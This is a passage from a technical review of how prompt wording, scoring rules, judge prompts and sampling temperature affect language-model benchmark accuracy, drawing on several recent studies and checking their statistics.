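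If the same ratio holds for the models in *RCScore*, and their runs at temperature 1.0 did involve random draws, chance explains the AIME results fairly well. Under those assumptions, scores for the four forms would differ by about 9 points on average across the ten models even if wording had no effect. The actual average was 7.7 points. For Qwen 2.5-72B, chance would produce a gap of 16.7 points roughly one time in nine, and any of the ten models could have shown such a gap.

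The larger benchmarks are better evidence that wording can matter. On GSM8K at temperature 1.0, Llama 3.2-3B scored 78.4% with the command and 71.8% with the exclamation. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so this gap is about four standard errors wide, too large to attribute to chance. Under greedy decoding, the gap was only 1.8 points. The odd exclamation apparently hurt this small model's accuracy when it sampled, but this result doesn't show that sentence form changes accuracy in general.

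### What repeated runs would settle

The missing measurement is the noise floor, or how much a score varies between runs with the same prompt and settings. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each and found that AIME 2024 scores varied by 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. They call this a standard deviation, but independent runs on 30 right-or-wrong items can't have one above 9.1 points, so the larger figures are probably full ranges. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

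For Qwen 2.5-72B, ten runs per form would reduce the standard error of the difference between two forms to about 2.4 points. That is easily small enough to confirm or refute a gap of 16.7 points, but not one of 3. The result would still apply only to those 30 problems, because repeated runs, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, reduce the noise on each problem without adding independent problems.

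Repeating the greedy runs wouldn't help much, because a second run should give nearly the same text. The two-problem gap in those results is probably a real difference between two particular prompts. But it isn't evidence about questions in general, because *RCScore* uses only one wording per form. With another polite question, a model might solve those two problems and miss three others.

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions at temperature zero, 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". They counted how many questions each model got right in at least 51, at least 90 or all 100 runs. Five of the six comparisons showed no significant difference. In the sixth, the share of questions GPT-4o mini passed at the 51-run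 threshold was 6.6 percentage points higher with "please".

GPT-4o's success rate differed between the two wordings by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 independent runs per wording, chance alone should rarely produce a difference of more than about 20 points. Gains on some questions nearly cancelled losses on others, so the total changed much less than the results on individual questions.

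### Similar replies and correct replies

Accuracy can stay level while the replies themselves change, and Jang and colleagues designed a measure for this called cross-response similarity. For each problem they take a model's four replies, one per sentence form, and compare them in all six possible pairs. Each pair gets three scores from 0 to 1:

- Structurality matches up sentences with similar meanings, then measures how many grammatical patterns they share. A pattern records a word's part of speech, its grammatical role and the part of speech of the word it depends on.
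- Lexicality averages ROUGE-L with a second measure that compares how often each word occurs and gives rare words more weight.
- Coherence checks whether matching passages come in the same order and position, and falls steeply if their content differs.

The overall score is the average of the three. Nothing in it depends on whether the answer is right.

Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.44 on GSM8K at temperature 1.0 and 0.67 under greedy decoding. The paper interprets such differences as greater stability of style. But two replies to the same prompt also differ at temperature 1.0, so the lower score combines the effects of wording and random sampling. The study has no same-prompt pairs with which to separate the two effects.

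Across the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, similarity correlated with accuracy at 0.66 at temperature 1.0 and 0.73 under greedy decoding. Jang and colleagues suggest using consistency as a proxy for reliability. Part of the correlation may come from differences between the benchmarks, since easy arithmetic leaves less room for different solutions than hard science does. Within a single benchmark, high similarity can accompany low accuracy. Under greedy decoding, Gemma 3-12B had the highest similarity of any model on AIME, at 0.57, and the lowest accuracy, solving one problem out of 30 with each form.

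### Differences within a single form

A difference in output between a command and a question means little if two commands can produce a difference as large. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, three versions of the opening instruction for each task, all of them commands. For multiple-choice questions, one version was "Answer the multiple-choice question correctly" and another was "Select the option that best answers the question". They used greedy decoding and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

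On multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation across the three commands was about 0.3 points or less for every model except the smallest. Arithmetic scores varied more. On one set of word problems, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. If two of the commands did about equally well, they would have scored roughly 92% each and the third about 55%. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain the low score, since the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 89% on the same problems with a deviation of only 1 point. The researchers also scored the tasks differently. They read multiple-choice answers directly from the logits of the four letters, but for arithmetic they had to extract a number from generated text.

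The same models varied far more when the instruction was unusual. Three differently worded prompts told the 9-billion-parameter model to identify the sentiment of financial news and then give the opposite, though only one explicitly ruled out the correct label. The model gave the true sentiment 56% of the time, with a standard deviation of 45 points.

Rearranging a sentence can also change the output, even if the sentence doesn't become a question. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested rewordings of a prompt for labelling text about investors. Restructuring the prompt's clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 points relative to the other wordings, while using synonyms moved them by a non-significant 3 points. These figures measure changes in the labels rather than accuracy, so they don't show which wording was better.

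### Saying it openly or hinting

Whether a request is stated openly or only hinted at seems to matter more than whether it is a question or a command. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested email assistants built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, a far more recent model than those in *RCScore*. Another model rewrote each request in several styles, and a judge discarded any version that no longer asked for the same thing. Two of the researchers checked 120 of the rewrites and agreed completely on whether each kept the original intent.

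Rewrites that stated the request openly, as a question or a command, raised the score by 0.3 points on questions about an email archive and lowered it by 2.0 and 2.6 points on two tests of carrying out tasks. None of these changes was significant. Rewrites that conveyed the request through a hint, a stated need or an observation lowered the scores by 3.2, 22.4 and 10.7 points, in the same order. The agents mainly left out required actions and seldom took wrong ones. Some of that may be sensible caution, since a person might also hesitate to send an email because of a hint. The test doesn't compare questions with commands directly, because the open rewrites could be either.

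Other work on statements gives mixed results. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models can track a story character's false beliefs. Instruction-tuned models averaged 62% when answering questions and 59.4% when completing sentences, but the best single score came from sentence completion. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) varied sentence form in a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

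In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) took one block of commands from a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer writes for a model) and rewrote it as a list of settings, such as "Disabled" and "Required". Scores then varied 81% less between English, Mandarin, French and Spanish. Most of the effect came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from ignoring the Mandarin version to following it every time. The test covered a single instruction, and the rewrite changed the layout as well as the grammar, so the list format may have helped as much as the removal of commands.

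### How people phrase their requests

A tester also needs to know which forms people use. Šekrst and Karlić sampled 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled them first, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. Setting aside greetings and thanks, the shares were as follows:

| Form | Example | 2023 | 2025 |
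|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Translate the song. | 34.1% | 28.0% |
| Information question | Who wrote this song | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Statement | I need this song translated. | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Polite request as a question | Can you translate this song? | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Fragment | translate song | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted text alone | (song lyrics) | 3.9% | 7.6% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because a few prompts combine a question with a command. The fall in commands is about three standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it, but could easily explain the small change in information questions. The share of task requests that named the action also fell, from 62.9% to 48.0%. Part of that fall comes from follow-up messages such as "Try again", but the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

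These figures come from conversations that people chose to share, and ChatGPT gained many new users between the two samples, so they don't show that anyone changed their habits. A smaller sample from forums about prompt writing suggested the opposite trend, towards more explicit requests.

Commands made up little more than a quarter of requests in the 2025 sample, so a benchmark that uses only commands omits the forms that most requests take. A tester who wants a score to reflect ordinary use should also include information questions and statements of need, with several wordings of each form so that its result doesn't depend on one sentence. Polite questions help isolate the effect of grammar because they can express the same request as a command, but at 5% of requests they should get little weight in an average. Fragments and pasted text need more testing. Their combined share doubled to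 about 17%, but *RCScore* tested neither, and Leidinger and colleagues included input without an instruction only as a baseline.

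## Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

Two papers did much to establish the view that language models are sensitive to the form of a prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only formatting, such as colons, capital letters and line breaks, and compared ten formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst format had a median of 7.5 percentage points and reached 76 for LLaMA-2-13B. A search through 320 formats found a gap of 87.6 points on one task for LLaMA-2-70B. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) instead reworded the instructions, testing 20 models on 39 tasks. T0pp ranked first on one task under one paraphrase and ninth under another. When told to write a word that "excludes" a given letter, Flan-T5-XL succeeded 19% of the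 time. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" raised this to 81% but lowered the score of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%.

Some of these effects depended on how the researchers marked the answers. Sclar and colleagues also changed one formatting detail at a time. When they ranked the answer options by probability, 11% of these edits moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 24% when they required the reply to begin with the exact answer. Scoring may also explain a result from Mizrahi and colleagues. The model Nous-Hermes had to create a word without a given letter, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 65% when the instruction ended in a colon instead of a full stop. The colon is unlikely to have made the model better at spelling. It may have changed the form of the reply, for instance from a full sentence to a single word, and the scoring script may have accepted only one of those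 forms.

### The same models under two scoring rules

Hua and colleagues tested this idea in 2025. They ran four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts to produce the twelve templates. Where possible, the researchers scored the models twice, once by the benchmark's conventional rule and once with an LLM judge.

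The conventional rules can penalize a correct answer in different ways. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about novels and film scripts, the rule counts the words that a reply shares with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "50 years" and the model replies "Fifty years". Half the words in each answer appear in the other, so the score is 0.5. If another template produces the reply "50 years", the score is 1. A judge accepts both replies because they give the same answer, but a tester using the word-count rule records a large effect of wording.

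On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional rule was log-likelihood scoring, which becomes unreliable when the model is unlikely to reply with a bare letter. Five of the twelve templates made that reply unlikely because they required the choice to appear inside a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]".

Gemma 2 shows how much this can matter. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28, or 28 points. With four options, 25% is what guessing would give. Under the judge, the same model averaged 90% and the standard deviation fell to 0.005, or half a point. The template that produced a chance-level score evidently hadn't stopped the model from answering. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which must be a slip.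 Twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.)

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones, and averaged it over all pairs of templates:

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
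|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The two middle columns are the fair comparison because they cover the same models. Adding the commercial models raises the correlation partly by making the models easier to rank. If some models are much stronger than others, their order stays the same even when a change in prompt wording shifts each score by several points.

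On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, templates still disagreed considerably about how the models ranked when the judge did the scoring, with an average correlation of 0.50. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8, and swapping both the top pair and the bottom pair lowers it to 0.6, so two templates typically disagreed by more than that. The four models may have had such similar scores that small changes reordered them, but the original scoring rule can't explain the disagreement that remained after the researchers replaced it with the judge.

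On MATH, the conventional scoring rule simplifies algebraic expressions, so it accepts equivalent answers written in different forms. Rank agreement was about 0.96 under both this rule and the judge. A carefully written rule can therefore be as stable as a judge, at least when the model marks its final answer clearly. However, the MATH templates varied fairly little, mainly in labels such as "Problem" and "Task" and in the worked examples.

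Hua and colleagues also tested two earlier instruction-tuned models to check whether only newer models were insensitive to prompt wording. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching from conventional scoring to the judge cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. Like the newer models, it had been giving correct answers that the conventional scoring rule missed.

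This doesn't explain all the earlier results. Hua and colleagues didn't rerun Sclar's formats or Mizrahi's paraphrases. Sclar and colleagues' LLaMA-2-13B had no instruction tuning and relied on worked examples in the prompt to show what kind of answer to give, so formatting could plausibly have a larger real effect on it than on a chat model. Even in the new experiment, Qwen2 was an exception on ARC-Challenge, where conventional scoring didn't make it look much more sensitive than the judge's scoring did.

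### Questions that flip while the average holds

A lenient judge could make a model look stable by accepting bad answers. Hua and colleagues tried GPT-4o mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge, and it gave nearly the same average scores as Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judges differed most clearly on Gemini's own answers, where the standard deviation of scores across templates was 2 points with Gemini as judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o mini.

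They also had three students mark replies by hand. For each benchmark, the students saw one model's replies to 50 questions under all twelve templates. Over the whole sample, their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance). Agreement was weaker on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also disagreed more among themselves. Overall, leniency doesn't seem to explain the judge's stable scores.

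The students' marks also show what the averages conceal. For 73% of questions, the reply was right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the result:

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all twelve templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
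| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. The GPQA figure is hard to interpret that way, since the model got nearly half the questions right under some of the twelve templates and wrong under others. However, the measure is strict. It counts a question as inconsistent whether the model gets it right under eleven templates or only six.

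*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that distinguishes these cases. For each question, it calculates the share of prompt pairs in which one reply is right and the other wrong. Twelve prompts make 66 pairs. A question that the model gets right with eleven of the prompts has 11 mismatched pairs and scores 0.17, while one that it gets right with six has 36 and scores 0.55. The model's PromptSensiScore is the average over all questions.

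Hua and colleagues' agreement figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. They report Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With only two results, right and wrong, chance disagreement can't exceed one half. The overall kappa of 0.81 therefore implies that two randomly chosen templates gave different results on at most about 9.5% of questions. For GPQA, with a kappa of 0.67, the limit is about 16.5%. The chance that a user who rewords a question once will see the result change is therefore much lower than the 27% and 48% figures.

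The average can stay level despite these flips because gains offset losses, as they did when GPT-4o received "please" and "I order you". The flips may not matter to a developer who only compares average scores, but a person who asks one of the affected questions gets a different answer.

A model is most likely to change its answer when it is unsure. Zhuo and colleagues found that models were more robust to rewording when they gave the correct answer a higher probability. If the correct option has a probability of 0.90, a 10% drop to 0.81 leaves it far ahead. If it has a probability of 0.35 and the next option has 0.33, a 10% drop puts it behind. This could explain why Gemma 2 changed its answers so often on GPQA and so rarely on school science.

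### How far equivalent prompts can move a probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside the model. At each layer of its calculation, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states, h₀ and h₁. Liu and Chu asked how much the log probability of a particular next token y, usually the letter of the correct option, could differ between them. Their limit is

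|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where π is the probability and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The gradient, written ∇, measures how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. In words, the log probability can change by no more than the steepness at the starting point multiplied by the distance between the two states.

Liu and Chu first treat the model as linear near h₀, so the change in log probability equals the dot product of the gradient and the vector from h₀ to h₁. They then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The change reaches that limit only if the state moves exactly along the steepest direction. In this approximation, a move at right angles to the gradient leaves the log probability unchanged, however far the state moves.

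Liu and Chu measured both factors, the distance between equivalent prompts and the gradient, in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve templates from *ProSA*. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. They contrast this with an image classifier they trained, which moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive because they spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

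This explanation calls for caution. A high upper limit on the change in probability doesn't mean the change is large. The linear approximation works for states that are close together, but the main finding is that the states end up far apart. The comparison with the image classifier is also inconsistent, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, and a distance of 70 is possible only between unscaled vectors. Part of the growth in distance could come from hidden states getting longer in later layers.

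Their intervention provides stronger evidence. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the calculation continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the target token differed between equivalent prompts by an average of 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, three-quarters of the way through. The pattern was the same in all eleven models. Some reduction was inevitable because the remaining layers started from the other prompt's state. Still, the experiment shows that the difference arises in the model's internal calculation, before any parser or judge processes a reply.

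A measure based on the next token can't distinguish a change of answer from a change in how the model begins its reply. Some of the twelve templates end with "Answer:", where a letter is the natural next token. Others end after the last option, where a reply could naturally begin with a sentence. The probability of a bare letter should differ between these templates even if the model would eventually choose the same option. Hua and colleagues found this artefact in log-likelihood scoring.

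Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied smaller changes to templates, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". They split a model's preference for the correct answer into the effects of groups of words. The phrase "green hand", for example, can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. To isolate the joint effect of such a pair, they take the model's output with both words present, subtract the two outputs with only one present, and add the output with both hidden. Larger groups follow the same pattern with more terms.

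Qin and colleagues compared equivalent templates and found that most of the important effects changed even where the model's final output stayed the same. In their example cases, 60 to 80% of these effects reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. So an unchanged answer doesn't mean the model combined the words in the same way. But the method may exaggerate the instability. The effect of a four-word group combines sixteen outputs, most of them for questions with missing words, and small changes in each can add up. Consistent with this, the effects that involved many words were the most unstable. A user also sees only the answer, so changes that cancel out before the answer do no direct harm.

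### Judges have prompts too

When testers replace conventional scoring rules with LLM judges, the wording of the judge's prompt can also affect the scores. Hua and colleagues compared two judge models but didn't systematically reword the judge's instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured that effect in *JudgeSense*, using 880 items and 25 judges.

Each item came with two instructions that asked for the same decision. One factuality pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Every judge received each instruction twice. The repeats showed how often the judge disagreed with itself on an identical prompt, which is its noise floor. The cost of rewording is then

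agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

Claude Haiku, for instance, gave the same factuality verdict 100% of the time on identical prompts and 95.6% of the time across wordings, so rewording cost it 4.4 points. The averages for the judges whose repeat agreement was at least 90% were:

| What the judge decides | Change in agreement due to rewording |
|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
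| Whether a statement is factually correct | −5.7 points |
| Which of two responses people preferred | −4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | −3.4 points |

Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When the researchers counted 4 and 5 as high and everything else as low, the loss shrank to 7.4 points. They had set 2 points as the smallest loss worth caring about. Only the average losses for coherence and factuality were clearly above that threshold when the researchers grouped the judges by company, which they did because models from one company tend to share weaknesses.

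The 90% requirement matters because a noisy judge can look more robust to rewording than it is. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku through agent software instead of calling it directly, its agreement on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Agreement across wordings fell less, from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured effect of rewording therefore shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the judge had become less reliable on both measures.

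It is hard to check that two judge prompts mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after review, partly because one template had reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that followed both prompts correctly would have appeared inconsistent. The rebuilt version automatically checks for such reversals, but no independent reader has confirmed that its forty pairs of instructions are equivalent. A judge might reasonably treat "accurate" as a slightly different standard from "factually correct".

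Other tests found that judge prompts matter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent prompts changed GPT-4o mini's majority verdict on 2 of 10 questions and GPT-4.1 mini's on 3 of 10, with 20 trials per prompt. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and the inconsistency was greatest on questions that were already close calls. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports that raising a judge's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 moved its alignment score by at most 0.6 points, while small edits to the prompt could move it by 1 to 5 points. But its example of a small edit, removing an instruction to "default to 1.0", alters the prompt's meaning because it changes what the judge should do when in doubt.

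These results limit what a judged score means, but they don't overturn Hua and colleagues' main finding. Within each benchmark, their judge used the same instructions for replies to all twelve templates. Harsher or more lenient instructions could have lowered or raised all the scores, but wouldn't by themselves have made one template look better than another. Their judge was also given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. The judges in *JudgeSense* received no answer key, which leaves more room for doubt. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when two teams score their models with different judge prompts.

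### Do people answer more consistently?

One objection to the idea of prompt sensitivity is that people also answer differently when someone rewords a question, which is why survey designers choose their wording carefully. A model that learned from human text might simply reproduce this variation.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and models the same altered instructions in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*. Five open models labelled short texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony or emotion, giving 100 replies for each combination of prompt and text. People labelled only offensiveness and emotion, using a base instruction and four variants for each task. Ten people labelled each text under each instruction, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. This kept people from remembering their earlier answers, but meant that every comparison was between different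 groups of people.

Li and colleagues measured how far each variant moved the distribution of labels from the one under the base instruction. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The average divergence was higher for people (0.33) than for the models (0.22), but the models' divergence varied much more from one variant to another, with a standard deviation of 0.16 compared with 0.04 for people. They took this to mean that human answers were noisier overall but depended less on the particular instruction.

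The researchers acknowledge that the higher human average probably owes much to the small size of the groups. If a text is equally likely to get either of two labels, two groups of ten people who read identical instructions would still differ by two or more votes about half the time. The models' distributions were much less noisy because they came from 100 replies per prompt. A second group of people working from the base instruction would have shown how much of the 0.33 was noise.

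The difference in spread between the models' results and people's should also be interpreted carefully, because Li and colleagues chose the variants for the human study that had changed the models' answers either the most or the least. That choice spreads out the models' results, whereas nobody had selected the variants for their effect on people. A fairer comparison would have used variants chosen at random.

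In significance tests that pooled all the texts, some variants did change people's answers. Several of these changed the labels themselves, for example by offering finer grades of offensiveness or synonyms for the emotions, and it is reasonable to answer differently when the choices are different. Misspelling the labels and reversing their order also had significant effects on people's answers, though Li and colleagues found that both affected the models more.

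The comparison partly supports the objection. Part of what testers call brittleness also occurs in people, especially when the available answers change. But all of these tasks ask for subjective labels, so a shift from "slightly offensive" to "not offensive" isn't necessarily a mistake. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the study on objective tasks, where two different answers to the same item can't both be right.

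## What happens to accuracy as temperature rises

Temperature should be easier to test than wording, because a tester can change it without changing the prompt. But the 2022 InstructGPT study changed three other settings along with temperature, and most later studies either went no higher than 1.0 or used tasks on which models' accuracy was already low. La Rosa ran thirteen open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, using the same items, prompts and parser.

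The models had 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. Each answered 50 word problems from GSM8K and 50 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, three times at each temperature, and reasoned step by step before giving a final answer. In this part of the study no truncation sampler was active, so the software could draw any token in the vocabulary. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, 0.7 | MMLU-Pro, 1.0 | MMLU-Pro, 1.3 | GSM8K, 0.7 | GSM8K, 1.3 |
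|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 77.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 74.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3 | 59.3 | 32.7 | 81.3 | 72.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7 | 36.0 | 27.3 | 77.3 | 65.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3 | 40.7 | 22.0 | 86.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0 | 42.7 | 27.3 | 75.3 | 71.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3 | 34.7 | 20.0 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 92.7 | 88.7 |
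| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.3 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3 | 64.7 | 60.0 | 92.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 96.0 | 93.3 |

When temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, the first six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. La Rosa calls the first group fragile and the second robust. On GSM8K, only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B had large losses. Neither size nor age predicts which group a model falls into. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, lost less than a point on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 release, lost 29.

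La Rosa concludes that twelve of the thirteen models kept their accuracy up to a temperature of 1.0, with Llama-3.1-8B the exception. This slightly overstates the results, since Hermes-3 lost 11 points between 0.7 and 1.0 and Gemma-4-E4B lost 8. But Hermes-3 lost nothing over the same range in a second run, and Gemma-4-E4B recovered 3 points at 1.3, so both dips may be noise. With 50 items, the 95% interval around each loss on MMLU-Pro is often about ten points either way. That margin is wide enough to account for a loss of 5 points, but not Llama-3.1's loss of 38.

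The 50 MMLU-Pro questions were also all about business, because the test file groups questions by subject and La Rosa took the first 50. Three models answered a second set drawn from all 14 subjects. On that set, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 45% to 1%, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points and Gemma-3-12B lost 7.

### Where the lost answers go

A model can lose accuracy by answering wrongly or by giving no answer. To separate the two, La Rosa sorted replies into correct answers, wrong answers, and replies with no usable answer. The last group contains incorrect replies in which the parser found no answer or that reached the token limit (512 on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro). On MMLU-Pro, the share with no usable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in the six fragile models, while the share of wrong answers stayed level or fell.

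Llama-3.1-8B hit the length limit on 11% of its MMLU-Pro replies at temperature 0.7 and 86% at 1.3. One of those replies opened with a sensible plan to apply "the gross profit method" and ended in a stream of unrelated words, including "sediment conduit France called coaching". Claude Fable 5.1 labelled a sample of 152 replies from four models, including the parsing failures described earlier, without seeing which model or temperature had produced each one. Of the sixteen Llama-3.1 replies in the sample that had hit the limit, Claude labelled all eight from 1.3 as degenerate text and all eight from 0.7 as coherent reasoning that the limit had cut off.

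The fixed limits therefore affect the scores even at ordinary temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, OLMo-3 reached the limit on 47% of its MMLU-Pro replies and Qwen3.5 on 29%, so a higher limit might have raised both models' scores.

Neither of those models was in the labelled sample, so there is some doubt about what went wrong in them. Qwen3.5 hit the limit 13 points more often at 1.3 than at 0.7, but its accuracy fell by 29 points. Much of that drop seems to come from replies that ended before the limit but had no answer the parser recognised. Some of these replies may have given the right answer in an unexpected form, the same scoring problem that Hua and colleagues found with changes of wording.

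Among the replies that finished, accuracy at temperature 1.3 was lower than under greedy decoding for Hermes-3 and Mistral-7B, but not for Llama-3.1. Only 19 of Llama-3.1's 150 MMLU-Pro replies ended with the required sentence, but 79% of those were right, the same share as under greedy decoding on the same questions. Hermes-3's finished answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 64% under greedy decoding. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 25% and 46%, although La Rosa classes it as robust. Its label is less informative than the other models' labels because it started at about 30% on both tasks and had little accuracy to lose.

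### Why length matters and why the fall is sudden

The earlier one-in-three estimate for a 400-token reply follows from a simple formula. If each token has a small, independent chance q of derailing a reply for good, the share of n-token replies that stay intact is

(1 − q)^n

At a temperature of 0.7, the median GSM8K reply was 212 tokens long, about half the length of the median MMLU-Pro reply. For those two lengths, the formula gives:

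| Chance of derailing, per token | Intact after 212 tokens | Intact after 398 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 35% | 14% |

Even in the second row, a one-token answer would be unaffected 99.5% of the time. This is likely one reason the same models lost more accuracy on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, though the two tasks also differ in difficulty and format.

A modest rise in temperature can increase q enormously. Imagine a point in a reply where one next token makes sense and 50,000 others don't, each with a logit 20 below the sensible one. The temperature formula gives the chance of drawing a senseless token as

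q = 50,000 × exp(−20/T) / (1 + 50,000 × exp(−20/T))

If the logits of senseless tokens are 20 below the top token's, the chance of sampling one at a given step is about 0.01% at T = 1.0 and about 1% at T = 1.3. If that chance were the same at every step, 96% of 398-token replies would be free of senseless tokens at T = 1.0 and fewer than 2% at T = 1.3. With a gap of 22 instead of 20, 41% would be free of them at T = 1.3.

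The example is simpler than real text, where a model can recover from one odd word and a passage of gibberish makes further gibberish more likely. Still, it shows how two models with similar scores at 0.7 could score very differently at 1.3 because one gives unsuitable tokens slightly lower probabilities. La Rosa didn't measure this or identify a cause for the differences.

The example also implies that every model's accuracy should collapse at some temperature, and this happened to the three models that La Rosa tested up to 2.0. At 1.5, Llama-3.1-8B had lost 68 points on GSM8K compared with its score at 0.7, Qwen2.5-7B had lost 24, and Gemma-3-12B had lost 15. At 2.0, Gemma-3 had lost 84 of its original 92 points. In this study, "robust" means that a model maintains its accuracy up to a temperature of 1.3.

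### One base model, two kinds of post-training

Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B started as the same base model, but different teams did the post-training, which includes instruction tuning. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, Hermes-3 lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama-3.1 lost 38. The share of replies that hit the token limit rose by 38 percentage points for Hermes-3 and 75 for Llama-3.1.

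The two models had nearly equal accuracy at 0.7 and were pretrained on the same text. Apart from sampling error, post-training must therefore account for much of the gap. One pair of models is not enough to identify which part of post-training matters, and La Rosa did not test the base model by itself or intermediate versions from either team's training.

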